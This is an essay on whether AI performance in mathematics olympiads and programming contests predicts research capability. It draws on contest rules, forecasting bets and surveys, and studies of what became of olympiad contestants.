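# Olympiad mathematics and competitive programming as indicators of AI research capability

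## Mathematics olympiads, programming contests and the meaning of research capability

Mathematics olympiads and programming contests are timed competitions in which students solve problems that the organisers have written for the occasion and can already solve. AI developers run their systems on the same problems. People who forecast AI progress have followed the results, especially milestones such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or a high rating on the programming site Codeforces. Most of them were interested because they wanted to know when AI would be able to do research mathematics, build real software and, eventually, carry out AI research itself.

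### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The IMO began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries and, by its own account, now draws teams from more than 110. A team has up to six members, all under 20 and none yet at university. They work alone, with pen, ruler and compasses, and have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each is worth 7 points, so the maximum score is 42.

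Contestants submit written proofs. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but the right answer without a proof earns at most one point, as the research group Epoch AI (2025) noted in a preview of that year's contest. The problems get harder through each day. According to the preview, a competent mathematics undergraduate can routinely solve the opening problems, while the closing ones sometimes give professional mathematicians serious trouble.

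Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), the participating countries propose problems that no competition has used before. A committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and a jury of team leaders picks the six. Anyone who has seen the problems must keep them secret until the contest is over. Afterwards, each team's leaders and a group of the host's markers read the team's scripts independently, using a common marking scheme, and then meet to agree on a score. Disputes they cannot settle go to the jury.

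About half the contestants receive a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The actual share varies because contestants with the same total must receive the same medal. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) lists 55 golds among 666 contestants in 2026, almost exactly a twelfth, but 72 among 630 in 2025. The 2025 cutoff was 35 points, equivalent to five complete solutions. Only 26 contestants scored higher, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), which means 46 were tied on 35 and the jury could give gold only to all of them or to none.

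### Programming contests

In a programming contest, participants write short programs to solve precisely stated problems. A judging system runs each submission on hidden test cases, within limits on time and memory. This system is a verifier, a program or procedure that decides whether a submitted solution is correct.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO for school students. The IOI's rules for 2026 set three tasks on each of two days, with five hours a day and 100 points a task, for a maximum of 600. Each task has subtasks, and a program earns the points for a subtask only if it handles every test case in it. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per task and keep their best result on each subtask. For example, a contestant whose first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, and whose second earns 0 and 40, finishes with 70.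 According to the IOI's statistics, 28 of the 330 contestants in 2025 won gold, and the gold cutoff was 438.3 points.

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), each university team of three students shares one computer and has five hours to solve ten or more problems, with no partial credit. The team that solves the most problems wins. Ties go to the team with the lower total time, which includes a 20-minute penalty for each rejected submission on a problem the team later solves. Nearly 61,000 students entered the regional rounds of the 2026 season, and at most 140 universities received places at the World Finals. Only the top four teams there win gold, so gold is much rarer among ICPC finalists than among IMO contestants.

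Codeforces and AtCoder are websites that hold programming contests all year round, open to anyone. Codeforces rounds last two to three hours, according to the USACO Guide's *Frequent Contests*, and come in four divisions by difficulty. They provide a steady supply of new test material for AI models. For *CODEELO*, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 54 rounds from six months of 2024, even after leaving out the hardest division. AtCoder, a Japanese site, runs a 100-minute contest for beginners almost every week and says that 8,000 to 11,000 people usually take part. It also holds heuristic contests, which last four hours or as long as eleven days, in which entrants write programs to find the best approximate solution.

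Both sites give regular contestants a rating. The site estimates this number from someone's results against other contestants, so that the gap between two ratings corresponds to the chance that one person finishes ahead of the other, as Codeforces founder MikeMirzayanov (2015) explained in *Open Codeforces Rating System*.

### Research capability and software engineering

Research capability is the ability to choose, solve, check and explain problems whose answers nobody yet knows. Such problems, which have no known solution in the literature, are called open problems.

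Research starts with finding a question that is both worth answering and within reach. Solving it can take an afternoon or a decade, and sometimes the researcher finds that the question was badly put. Checking is harder than in a contest because there is no official solution to compare with, so the author and later the referees have to go through the argument itself. Then the author must explain the result well enough for other specialists to see why it is true and where else the idea might work. Finally, other people have to find a use for it, because a correct theorem that nobody builds on adds little to mathematics.

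A person or machine can have some of these abilities without the others. A system that proves a conjecture it was given has shown that it can solve problems, and perhaps that it can check solutions, but not that it can find questions. An olympiad paper mostly tests solving, with some checking and explaining, since the proof has to convince a marker. The problem committee has already chosen the problems, and nobody needs the results afterwards.

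Software engineering, the work of building and maintaining programs that other people depend on, divides up in a similar way. An engineer has to find out what the users need, which they may not be able to put into words, and then fit the change into existing code, often a great deal of it and mostly written by other people. Besides writing the new code, someone has to test and review it, explain it to colleagues, release it, and keep it running when the systems around it change. A contest programmer, by contrast, starts from a complete specification and an empty file. An IOI program can be at most 50 kibibytes, and its author never has to look at it again after the contest.

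AI research draws on both kinds of work. Researchers need ideas for experiments, software to run them on a large scale, and the judgement to tell a real effect from a flaw in the set-up.

### What an indicator can mean

An indicator, or proxy, is something easy to measure that people watch because they think it tracks something harder to measure. Economists, for example, follow building permits to anticipate construction in the months ahead. In AI, the term is common and used rather loosely. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) calls performance in programming contests "a strong indicator" of a model's reasoning and coding ability. People who call contest performance an indicator of research capability may be making any of three claims.

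The boldest claim is that any system that reaches a gold-level contest score can do research. A single system that reaches gold but cannot do research would refute it.

Another claim is that a gold-level score is necessary, so any system able to do research could also reach gold. A system that makes discoveries but would do badly at the olympiad counts against this, and Google's AlphaEvolve was an early, partial example. Shortly before the 2025 IMO, when no AI system had yet scored at gold level, Epoch AI noted that AlphaEvolve had already produced new results on some research-level mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve writes and improves algorithms that search for better numerical solutions, which a computer can then verify. Because this is a narrow kind of research, the example is compatible with a looser claim that research across mathematics as a whole takes the skills an olympiad tests.

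The remaining claim is only that AI reaches the contest milestone before it reaches research capability. Order in time is much weaker evidence of a connection than it looks. Children lose their milk teeth before they learn algebra, but losing them is not a requirement for learning it. The order is also of little use to a forecaster unless the delay is roughly known, because a milestone that might come six months or thirty years before the event is little help in planning.

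It is easy to confuse the claim that a gold medal is sufficient for research capability with the claim that it is necessary, but the two have quite different consequences. If gold were sufficient, any system that won it would already be capable of research, so the medal would give no advance warning. It can give a warning only if systems win it while they still lack something that research requires. If gold were necessary, research capability could not have arrived while the best systems still fell short of gold. Even if gold met none of these conditions, contest scores would still be worth watching if systems that do well in contests are more likely to be good at research than systems that do badly.

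### Terms for AI systems and their results

Most of the AI systems with recent contest successes are reasoning models. These are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, by breaking it into steps, checking them and changing approach when a step fails. The training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs so that the model produces more of them.

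The longer such a model works on a problem, the more test-time compute it uses, meaning computation done while answering rather than during training. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI told Scientific American that her team had the model it prepared for the 2025 olympiad work for hours instead of minutes, and that the extra time brought surprising gains.

Developers can also use the compute to run the model many times on one problem and keep the best result. A harness, or scaffold, organises these attempts. It is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and further tries. The harness that Ficek and colleagues built for the IOI has the model write up to 200 candidate programs for a task. It groups similar programs, submits ten varied ones to the judge, and passes the scores back to the model for the next round. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions the rules allow.

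On the 2025 problems, their smaller model averaged 291 points out of 600 with a single attempt at each task, enough for a bronze medal. With the harness, it averaged 468, comfortably above the gold cutoff. An AI system's contest score therefore means little without knowing how many attempts and how much computation it took. The same is true of ratings, and Quan and colleagues reported theirs with a limit of eight submissions per problem.

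Contamination is the presence of a test problem or its solution in a model's training data. A contaminated model may appear to solve a problem when it is reproducing a known answer. Researchers can remove known test problems from the training data, but copies and paraphrases are easy to miss. They can also use problems newer than the model, which is why Quan and colleagues tested only on recent rounds. In 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran their system on that year's IOI tasks before the organisers published them.

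A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a small program can check every step. The best-known such language is Lean. A human or machine states the theorem in Lean and then supplies the proof, which Lean's core checking program accepts only if each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. Ordinary proofs, including those at the IMO, are written in natural language, and a human expert has to judge whether they are correct. Some AI systems, such as Google's AlphaProof, write their proofs only in Lean.

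If Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the statement as written. Someone still has to check that the statement matches the intended theorem, which is usually easy for an olympiad problem but can be tricky when the subject is new. An accepted proof may also be unreadable, and explaining it is a part of research that formal checking doesn't cover.

### Why forecasters watched contests

Contests had practical advantages over most other tests of AI. The problems were new, so contamination was less of a worry than with a fixed set of questions that had been online for years. The grading could also come from outside the company whose system was being tested, though this was not automatic. In 2025, three former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs outside the official process. A year later, the Chinese company Xiaohongshu announced a perfect score under the IMO's official judging, according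 to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Mathematics suits outside grading because experts tend to agree on whether a proof is correct.

Contest results also place AI on a human scale. Most people have no idea whether 70 per cent on a technical benchmark is good, but they know roughly what a gold medal is. Contest dates are set in advance, so anyone who had bet on an AI gold at the 2025 IMO, held on 15 and 16 July, knew when to look for the result.

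Epoch AI pointed out a drawback of the human scale before the 2025 contest, calling medals "a fickle metric". The gold cutoff depends only on how the human contestants score, and people and AI systems find different problems hard. In three of the ten years before 2025, four complete solutions were enough for gold, and in the others it took five. An AI system could win gold in a year whose problems suited it and miss gold in another with no change in its ability.

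Even people close to the contests disagree about what the results are worth. In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, Bradford (2026), a high-school student himself, disagrees with the common argument that solving olympiad problems is no meaningful capability for a system with access to vastly more mathematics, because the problems are designed to be solvable with techniques a keen high-school student knows. For forecasters, the question is how much AI's reaching olympiad gold and the top programming ratings revealed about when it would be able to do research mathematics, real software engineering and AI research. The record can now help answer that question.

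## What forecasters predicted about contest milestones and what they took them to mean

In November 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, were looking for a prediction they disagreed on that could be checked within a few years. They had long argued about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps, but most of their disagreements were about events too far off to check. Their disagreement about the olympiad could be checked sooner. More than three years before the result, Christiano wrote down both forecasts and how much an AI gold medal would change his views about AI in general.

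### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

Christiano published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in early 2022 as *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at any of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an open challenge to build such a system. Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. The Grand Challenge also required developers to make their system public before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky saw that a capable system could fail this requirement, so his figure was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025.

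Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had done much research for his forecast. Christiano had revised his after looking up past problems and medal cutoffs, but he had never worked in the field, and Yudkowsky had spent less time on his. They had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could risk a surprising prediction, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve soon enough.

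Christiano gave a separate 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem on one of the papers. He decided in advance that this would be problem 6, unless that was a geometry problem, or an algebra problem when problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 would count instead. The rule reflected his view that software could already solve most olympiad geometry problems and many inequalities, while hard problems that need an idea devised specifically for them seemed far out of reach.

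Christiano's intuition was mainly about the hardest problems, and he regarded the medal as a noisier test of it. Human contestants who solve those problems usually win gold, but a machine might win gold without solving them. Two of the six problems are often easy, two more can turn out to be, and an AI had four years to get a favourable paper. A reader who had served on the jury of another olympiad, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, gave the 2015 IMO as an example. He estimated that a program with specialised solvers for geometry and certain kinds of equation might have scored 35 points that year without being close to solving problem 6. Christiano agreed that the 2015 paper would have suited a machine, but expected most papers to include too many problems that would not.

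AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 but did not solve the hardest problem. A reader later reported under Christiano's post that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed the result. Yudkowsky therefore won on gold, but the result did not count against Christiano's 4 per cent forecast for the hardest problem.

### Scoring the forecasts

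The two men staked credibility, which they measured in bits. The winner's gain is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of his probability for the actual outcome to the loser's, so he gains one bit if he gave that outcome twice the probability that the loser did.

Christiano treated the forecasts as exactly 8 per cent for himself and 16 per cent for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky would then earn log₂(16/8) = 1 bit if an AI won gold. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), about 0.13 bits, which he rounded to an eighth. His possible gain was much smaller because both men expected no gold and he was only somewhat more confident of it.

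Someone who had trusted them equally beforehand and applied the rule strictly would now give Yudkowsky's forecasts twice the weight of Christiano's. If there had been no gold, Christiano's forecasts would have got only 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky's. Christiano first put these weights in the main text of his post, then moved them to a footnote after a reader objected that a factor of 1.05 for a Yudkowsky win would be more accurate. The objection is reasonable, because the bet compared only a few hours of each man's thinking, and people mainly wanted to know whose general picture of AI was better.

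The bet could also be expected to reveal little. By his own estimate of a 16 per cent chance of gold, Yudkowsky stood to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits on average. Christiano, by his own estimate of 8 per cent, stood to gain about 0.04. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could win more by naming a higher figure in advance, but Yudkowsky kept his at 16 per cent. At one in three, for example, he would have gained about two bits from a gold and lost nearly half a bit without one.

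### How much a gold medal was supposed to change

Working out what a gold medal implies about the future of AI requires comparing two hypotheses, whereas bits of credit compare two forecasters. The usual measure for comparing hypotheses is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Multiplying the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence by the Bayes factor gives the odds afterwards.

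Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. This update would double his odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which is a Bayes factor of 2.

He also said that a gold by 2025 might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very rapid jump from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability, from 30 to 50 per cent, because it would suggest that the pace of progress depended more on how much engineering effort people chose to make than on slow, regular improvement as models grew. That change moves the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a Bayes factor of 7/3, or about 2.33.

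These numbers, together with his 8 per cent for gold, imply that he gave an olympiad gold by 2025 about a 13 per cent chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040, and a little over 6 per cent if it was not. Because gold was unlikely either way, its absence would have lowered his 25 per cent for transformative AI only slightly, to just under 24.

A factor of 2 is substantial for a single school competition but modest for something supposed to signal that transformative AI is coming. Moving someone from 25 to 90 per cent would require multiplying their odds by 27. Christiano offered his figures loosely, with a "perhaps" and an "or something like that", but they show that he did not regard gold as close to proof of anything.

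He also listed matters on which the result would say little:

- It would not reveal much about the deep nature of intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems.
- It would be a poor test of extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend in olympiad performance to extrapolate.
- Nor would it test his view that progress is continuous in crowded fields, as few people had invested in theorem proving.
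- Theorem proving had little economic value, so the result would not bear on whether heavy investment in valuable uses of AI would come before any dramatic acceleration.

The middle two points make the olympiad harder to use as a forecasting tool. Christiano's evidence for a hard takeoff and his reasons for caution both came from the fact that a neglected field can advance suddenly once a few companies decide to spend money on it. Such an advance reflects their decision as well as the general state of AI.

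Christiano had said he would update in the same direction, but by somewhat less, if an AI won gold in some of the four years without being able to solve the hardest problems. That happened in 2025, which on his terms justified a Bayes factor between 1 and 2 for transformative AI by 2040. Bronze or silver would have justified no change, because he thought those much more likely, at perhaps 20 per cent.

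A Bayes factor also depends on what people already know when the evidence arrives. Christiano's figures were for someone looking ahead from early 2022. By the week of the 2025 contest, the baseline was already high. Epoch AI stressed this in its preview, which distinguished results that would cause excitement from results that would be informative. Anyone who had followed the field had already updated on much of the evidence before the medal came.

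### The tournament of 2022

Christiano was not unusually pessimistic about olympiad gold. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity and about shorter-term questions, including progress in AI. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions.

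The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the tournament's superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching olympiad gold by the time it did, and its domain experts 8.6 per cent. The experts' figure was almost the same as Christiano's. One reader of his post had expected most people working in deep learning to give a figure above Yudkowsky's 16 per cent, while Christiano guessed that most AI academics would side with him. The tournament results fit Christiano's guess better, though the domain experts were a much smaller group than either man had in mind.

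The same logarithms roughly measure how surprised each forecaster should have been. An outcome given a probability of one half counts as one bit of surprise, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The gold result amounted to 2.6 bits for Yudkowsky, 3.6 for Christiano, 3.5 for the tournament's experts and 5.4 for its superforecasters. The comparison is rough because the forecasts were made in different months and their exact terms varied.

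Olympiad gold was the largest of the participants' several misses on AI. They also forecast language models' scores on three sets of test questions: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). Across all four, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and domain experts gave them 24.6 per cent. By 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost more, and machines captured less carbon dioxide from the air, than either group had expected, so general caution about new technology does not explain their low probabilities on AI.

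The tournament results give little reason to put more trust in the experts' wider views about AI. Over all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and the level of long-term risk they predicted. The question of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists bears more directly on timing and is still open. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent.

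### The interval that AI researchers expected

Three surveys of AI researchers covered both contest success and research, so they give some indication of how long people expected to wait between the two, which the bet and the tournament's olympiad question do not. The contest milestone was for an AI to perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. This is a higher standard, relative to the other entrants, than an olympiad gold medal.

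The corresponding research milestone was for AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and to come up with the theorems itself. A single published theorem would not meet it, and neither would any number of proofs of conjectures that people had supplied.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents estimated either the years by which each milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible, or its chances of being feasible within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 per cent after 33.8 years for the Putnam and 43.4 years for publishable theorems, a gap of 9.6 years.

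The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022 with almost identical questions (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The writer Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives the new median dates as 2027 for the Putnam and 2037 for theorems. Both dates were much earlier than in the previous survey, but they were still ten years apart.

The third survey, in October 2023, was much larger, with 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents expected the Putnam task to be feasible within ten years and publishable theorems in 22. A new question covered solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input, which respondents put 27 years away.

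| Survey | Match the best Putnam entrants | Routinely prove publishable theorems | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 2050 | about 2059 | 9.6 years |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| 2023 | by 2033 | 2045 | at least 12 years |

The intervals between the forecast dates are less stable than they look. The organisers asked a random subset of respondents about each milestone, so in 2016 the Putnam date came from 45 people and the theorem date from 31. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent that year considered four tasks out of 39. Nobody had to estimate the time between the two achievements. The interval is the difference between two group forecasts, and it changes with the method of averaging. For 2016, Alexander lists medians of 2051 and 2066, which are fifteen years apart.

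Respondents expected AI research to be automated much later than mathematics. In 2016 the median time until machines could fully take over the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 years among those who had studied in Europe to almost 124 among those who had studied in North America. Part of the difference between AI research and mathematics comes from how the questions were worded. Grace and colleagues obtained a median of 45 years when they asked about machines outperforming people at every task, and 122 years when they asked about automating every occupation, though the two questions are nearly equivalent.

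Opinions differ on how seriously to take such forecasts. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey's predictions about narrow tasks and thought the respondents had done fairly well. They had expected nine milestones to be reached by early 2023, and he counted ten. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.21. A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. If they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26.

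Alexander was more sceptical, mainly because of the 2022 survey. Its respondents predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but his judges ruled that a program had already reached that level in 2019. The judges also ruled that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away. The order in which respondents expected AI to master tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

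That correlation matters more here than the Brier score, because respondents can get the overall number of achievements about right with little idea of which will come first, and the interval between two milestones depends on their order. Alexander suspects that many respondents simply chose a time that sounded right for how hard a task seemed, a few years for easy tasks and about fifty for hard ones. If so, the ten-year gap between the Putnam and publishable theorems may reflect little more than a feeling that research is harder than contests.

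### Wrong about the contest or wrong about what follows

When a contest milestone arrives earlier than forecast, the error alone does not determine how to revise the forecast for research. Suppose someone in 2022 accepted the survey's medians of 2027 for the Putnam and 2037 for publishable theorems, and the Putnam milestone then arrived in 2025. They could keep the ten-year interval and move the theorems to 2035. They could instead decide that contests were easier for machines than anyone had thought, leave the theorems at 2037 and accept a longer interval. They could also reasonably conclude that AI was advancing faster at mathematics of every kind and shorten the interval.

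Some disagreements among forecasters look like disagreements about speed but are about what benchmark gains mean. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But someone can expect rapid gains and still think human-level AI is decades away if they doubt that benchmarks track it closely. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. A new benchmark record would therefore do little to settle their dispute.

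Christiano's figures also separate the two kinds of error. The 2025 result counted against his 8 per cent forecast about the contest, but it did not test his Bayes factor of 2, which was a judgement about what a gold would imply. He could have been badly wrong about the date and still right that gold should only double the odds, or the reverse.

In 2023, the surveyed researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in about 2050. AI was proving famous open theorems by 2026, within a year and a half of its first olympiad gold, so their forecast was about 24 years too late. Their date for the Putnam was 2033 at the latest. If olympiad gold in 2025 can stand in for the Putnam, their contest forecast was at most eight years too late. Roughly 16 years or more of the error therefore came from overestimating the interval between the contest milestone and the open problem. A researcher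 who had known in 2023 when the first gold would come, but had kept the same interval, would still have expected a famous problem to remain unsolved until at least 2042.

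## Whether contest skill goes with research skill in people and in AI models

A forecaster can use the interval between a contest milestone and a research milestone only if contest skill and research skill are connected. The usual case for a connection starts with people and then moves to machines:

1. People who score highly in contests tend to do well in research.
2. They do so because contests and research draw on one underlying ability.
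3. A machine that gets the score must have that ability too.

A gold-level contest score may not mean that an AI model can do research, or soon will. Contest scores might predict research careers in people only because keen students pursue both, and a model might reach the same score using methods that people can't.

### What became of olympiad contestants

The best evidence about people comes from *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020), which followed the 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. The two economists looked up each name in a genealogy of mathematics doctorates and in a database of mathematical publications and citations up to 2015. Because they included every contestant, later success did not affect who was in the sample.

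About 22 per cent of the contestants had earned a doctorate in mathematics. After controlling for contestants' country and year, Agarwal and Gaule estimated that each additional olympiad point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. By this estimate, a contestant who scored 35 points was about 20 percentage points more likely to earn the doctorate than one who scored 15.

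Individual careers still varied widely. Score, country and year together accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation in publications (on a logarithmic scale), according to Agarwal and Gaule's online appendix. The hardest problems, 3 and 6, were the most informative. A point on either raised the chance of a doctorate by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a point on the other four. This fits Christiano's view that the hardest problems are a better test than the medal.

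Contestants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and received 56 per cent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule could not tell how much of this gap came from weaker universities, lack of money or a preference for other careers.

The differences were largest at the top. A gold medallist with a mathematics doctorate was fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading departments. The exact multiple is uncertain because there were only 145 such gold medallists, and only about ten of the 4,710 contestants won a Fields Medal. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) found a similar pattern among the winners of 126 major scientific awards from 2010 to 2023. One in 56 IMO gold medallists had won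 such an award, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists.

Of the 30 mathematicians chosen for the Fields Medal from 1998 to 2026, 14 had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), though none of the four chosen in 2022 had. Two of the four medallists in 2026, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, had won olympiad gold, according to the IMO's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026). Among winners of mathematics prizes in general, Agarwal and colleagues found a much lower share of former contestants, 12.6 per cent. They point out that the Fields Medal has an age limit of 40, which may favour people who show promise early, as contests do.

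Olympiad success is a good sign in a young mathematician but not a requirement, and the best contestants don't reliably become the best researchers. Elon Lindenstrauss and Akshay Venkatesh both won Fields Medals after taking only bronze at the olympiad, Venkatesh at the age of 12. *Why the tails come apart* illustrates the general pattern with baseball pitches. A ball's speed leaving the pitcher's hand correlates closely with its speed over the plate, but the fastest balls by one measure are not the fastest by the other.

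### Norvig's remark about programmers

The best-known evidence on programming seemed to count against contest skill. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, said in a talk that winning programming contests had turned out to be a negative factor for job performance at Google. He suggested that contest winners were used to producing a solution fast and moving on, whereas the job rewarded people who took their time and made sure things were right. The remark spread widely in 2015, and people have quoted it against contest programmers since.

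By Bartholomew Furrow's account, a team at Google in the mid-2000s trained a model to predict employees' performance from many facts about them, and contest participation got a negative weight. *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (Furrow, 2017) gives several reasons to discount this result. Furrow had been engineering lead for Google's own contest, Code Jam. The model recorded only whether someone had taken part, so the winner of a major tournament counted the same as someone who had done badly in a minor regional round. A single weight is also hard to interpret when the facts overlap. His main reason was that Google had put too much emphasis on contests when hiring. Furrow himself got an internship after one phone interview, with a physics degree, no experience and a good Code Jam result.

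Hiring of this kind can create a negative correlation where none existed. Suppose nine people apply for jobs, and the employer scores each from 1 to 3 on both contest results and ability at the job. Every combination of scores occurs once, so contest results are unrelated to job ability among the applicants. The employer adds the two scores and hires everyone with a total of at least 4.

| Contest score | Job ability of applicants | Average | Job ability of those hired | Average |
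|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

The correlation is zero among the nine applicants and −0.5 among the six hires. Among the hires, contest winners are the weakest employees on average, because a top contest score was enough to get a poor worker hired, while someone with a bad score had to be excellent at the job. This is called Berkson's paradox. *Berkson's paradox* (2015) explains Norvig's remark with a similar example, in which students are selected on a combined score.

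The effect can reverse a real positive relationship. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) describes a simulation in which contest skill and job ability had a slight positive correlation in the whole population. The correlation among the simulated employer's staff stayed positive, at almost 0.2, when the employer hired perfectly, but became negative when it gave contests too much weight. Norvig gave a similar example in a 2009 interview reproduced in *Interviewing* (2010), saying that one of the best predictors of success at Google was having received the worst possible score from one interviewer. Anyone hired despite such a score must have greatly impressed someone else.

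Norvig later withdrew the finding about contests, explaining that the correlation had appeared in a small initial data set and went away when Google gathered more data. That leaves no good evidence that contest programmers make worse engineers. It doesn't show that they make better ones either, though selection at hiring could hide a positive correlation.

Informatics olympiad results provide some evidence about success in science, though not in engineering. Agarwal and colleagues found that informatics gold medallists were about 17 times as likely to win a major scientific prize as undergraduates from ten leading universities. Mathematics gold medallists were about 70 times as likely. Of the top 100 scorers at each olympiad in 2000, 46 per cent in informatics and 65 per cent in mathematics had gone on to a doctorate.

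### One ability or a bundle of them

Contest scores might predict research success because a medal itself helps a contestant's career. Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing contestants who had just reached a medal cutoff with those who had just missed it. The two groups should have been almost equally able, so any large difference in their careers would have come from the medal. They estimated that reaching the cutoff raised the chance of a doctorate by 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5. An effect of a few points is possible, but the medal itself probably explains little of the overall relationship between contest scores and research success.

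The remaining explanation lies in the contestants themselves, but the study does not separate the traits that might be involved. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean problem-solving capacity in the teenage years, whether innate or gained through practice. Enthusiasm could also explain some of the correlation, because a student who loves mathematics is more likely both to train hard for the olympiad and to choose a career in mathematics. Some evidence suggests an ability that extends beyond mathematics. Former IMO contestants won 11 of the prizes outside mathematics that Agarwal and colleagues counted, more than former informatics contestants won in all fields combined.

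Psychologists have argued about the same question for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence as the cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human test results. Krakauer stresses that such a factor need not correspond to a single mental capacity. It could also arise if each test draws on many small abilities, some of which the tests share.

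Which explanation is right hardly matters for predicting a student's career. If the abilities usually occur together in people, seeing some of them is a reason to expect the rest. The explanation matters a great deal for an AI model, because developers can train some of the abilities without the others. AlphaGo, for example, played go better than any human but could do nothing else.

### Whether models good at one test are good at others

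Today's language models are much broader than AlphaGo, and their scores on different tests tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared model rankings across more than a dozen benchmarks, or standard tests. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two in mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

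Benchmarks rank AI models so similarly that Epoch AI combines 39 of them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the underlying scores, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. That sum captured about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. The weight was 0.28 for mock questions from an American school mathematics contest, 0.23 for a test of repairs to real software, and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath problems.

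Some of this agreement comes from models improving over time. Suppose developers release two models a year for three years, and each model takes two tests. In the first year, one model scores 20 on the first test and 30 on the second, and the other scores 30 and 20. The second year's pair scores 30 points higher on both tests, and the third year's pair 30 points higher again. Across all six models, the correlation between the tests is 0.92, yet each year the model that does better on one test does worse on the other. The overall correlation would mislead anyone choosing between models from the same year.

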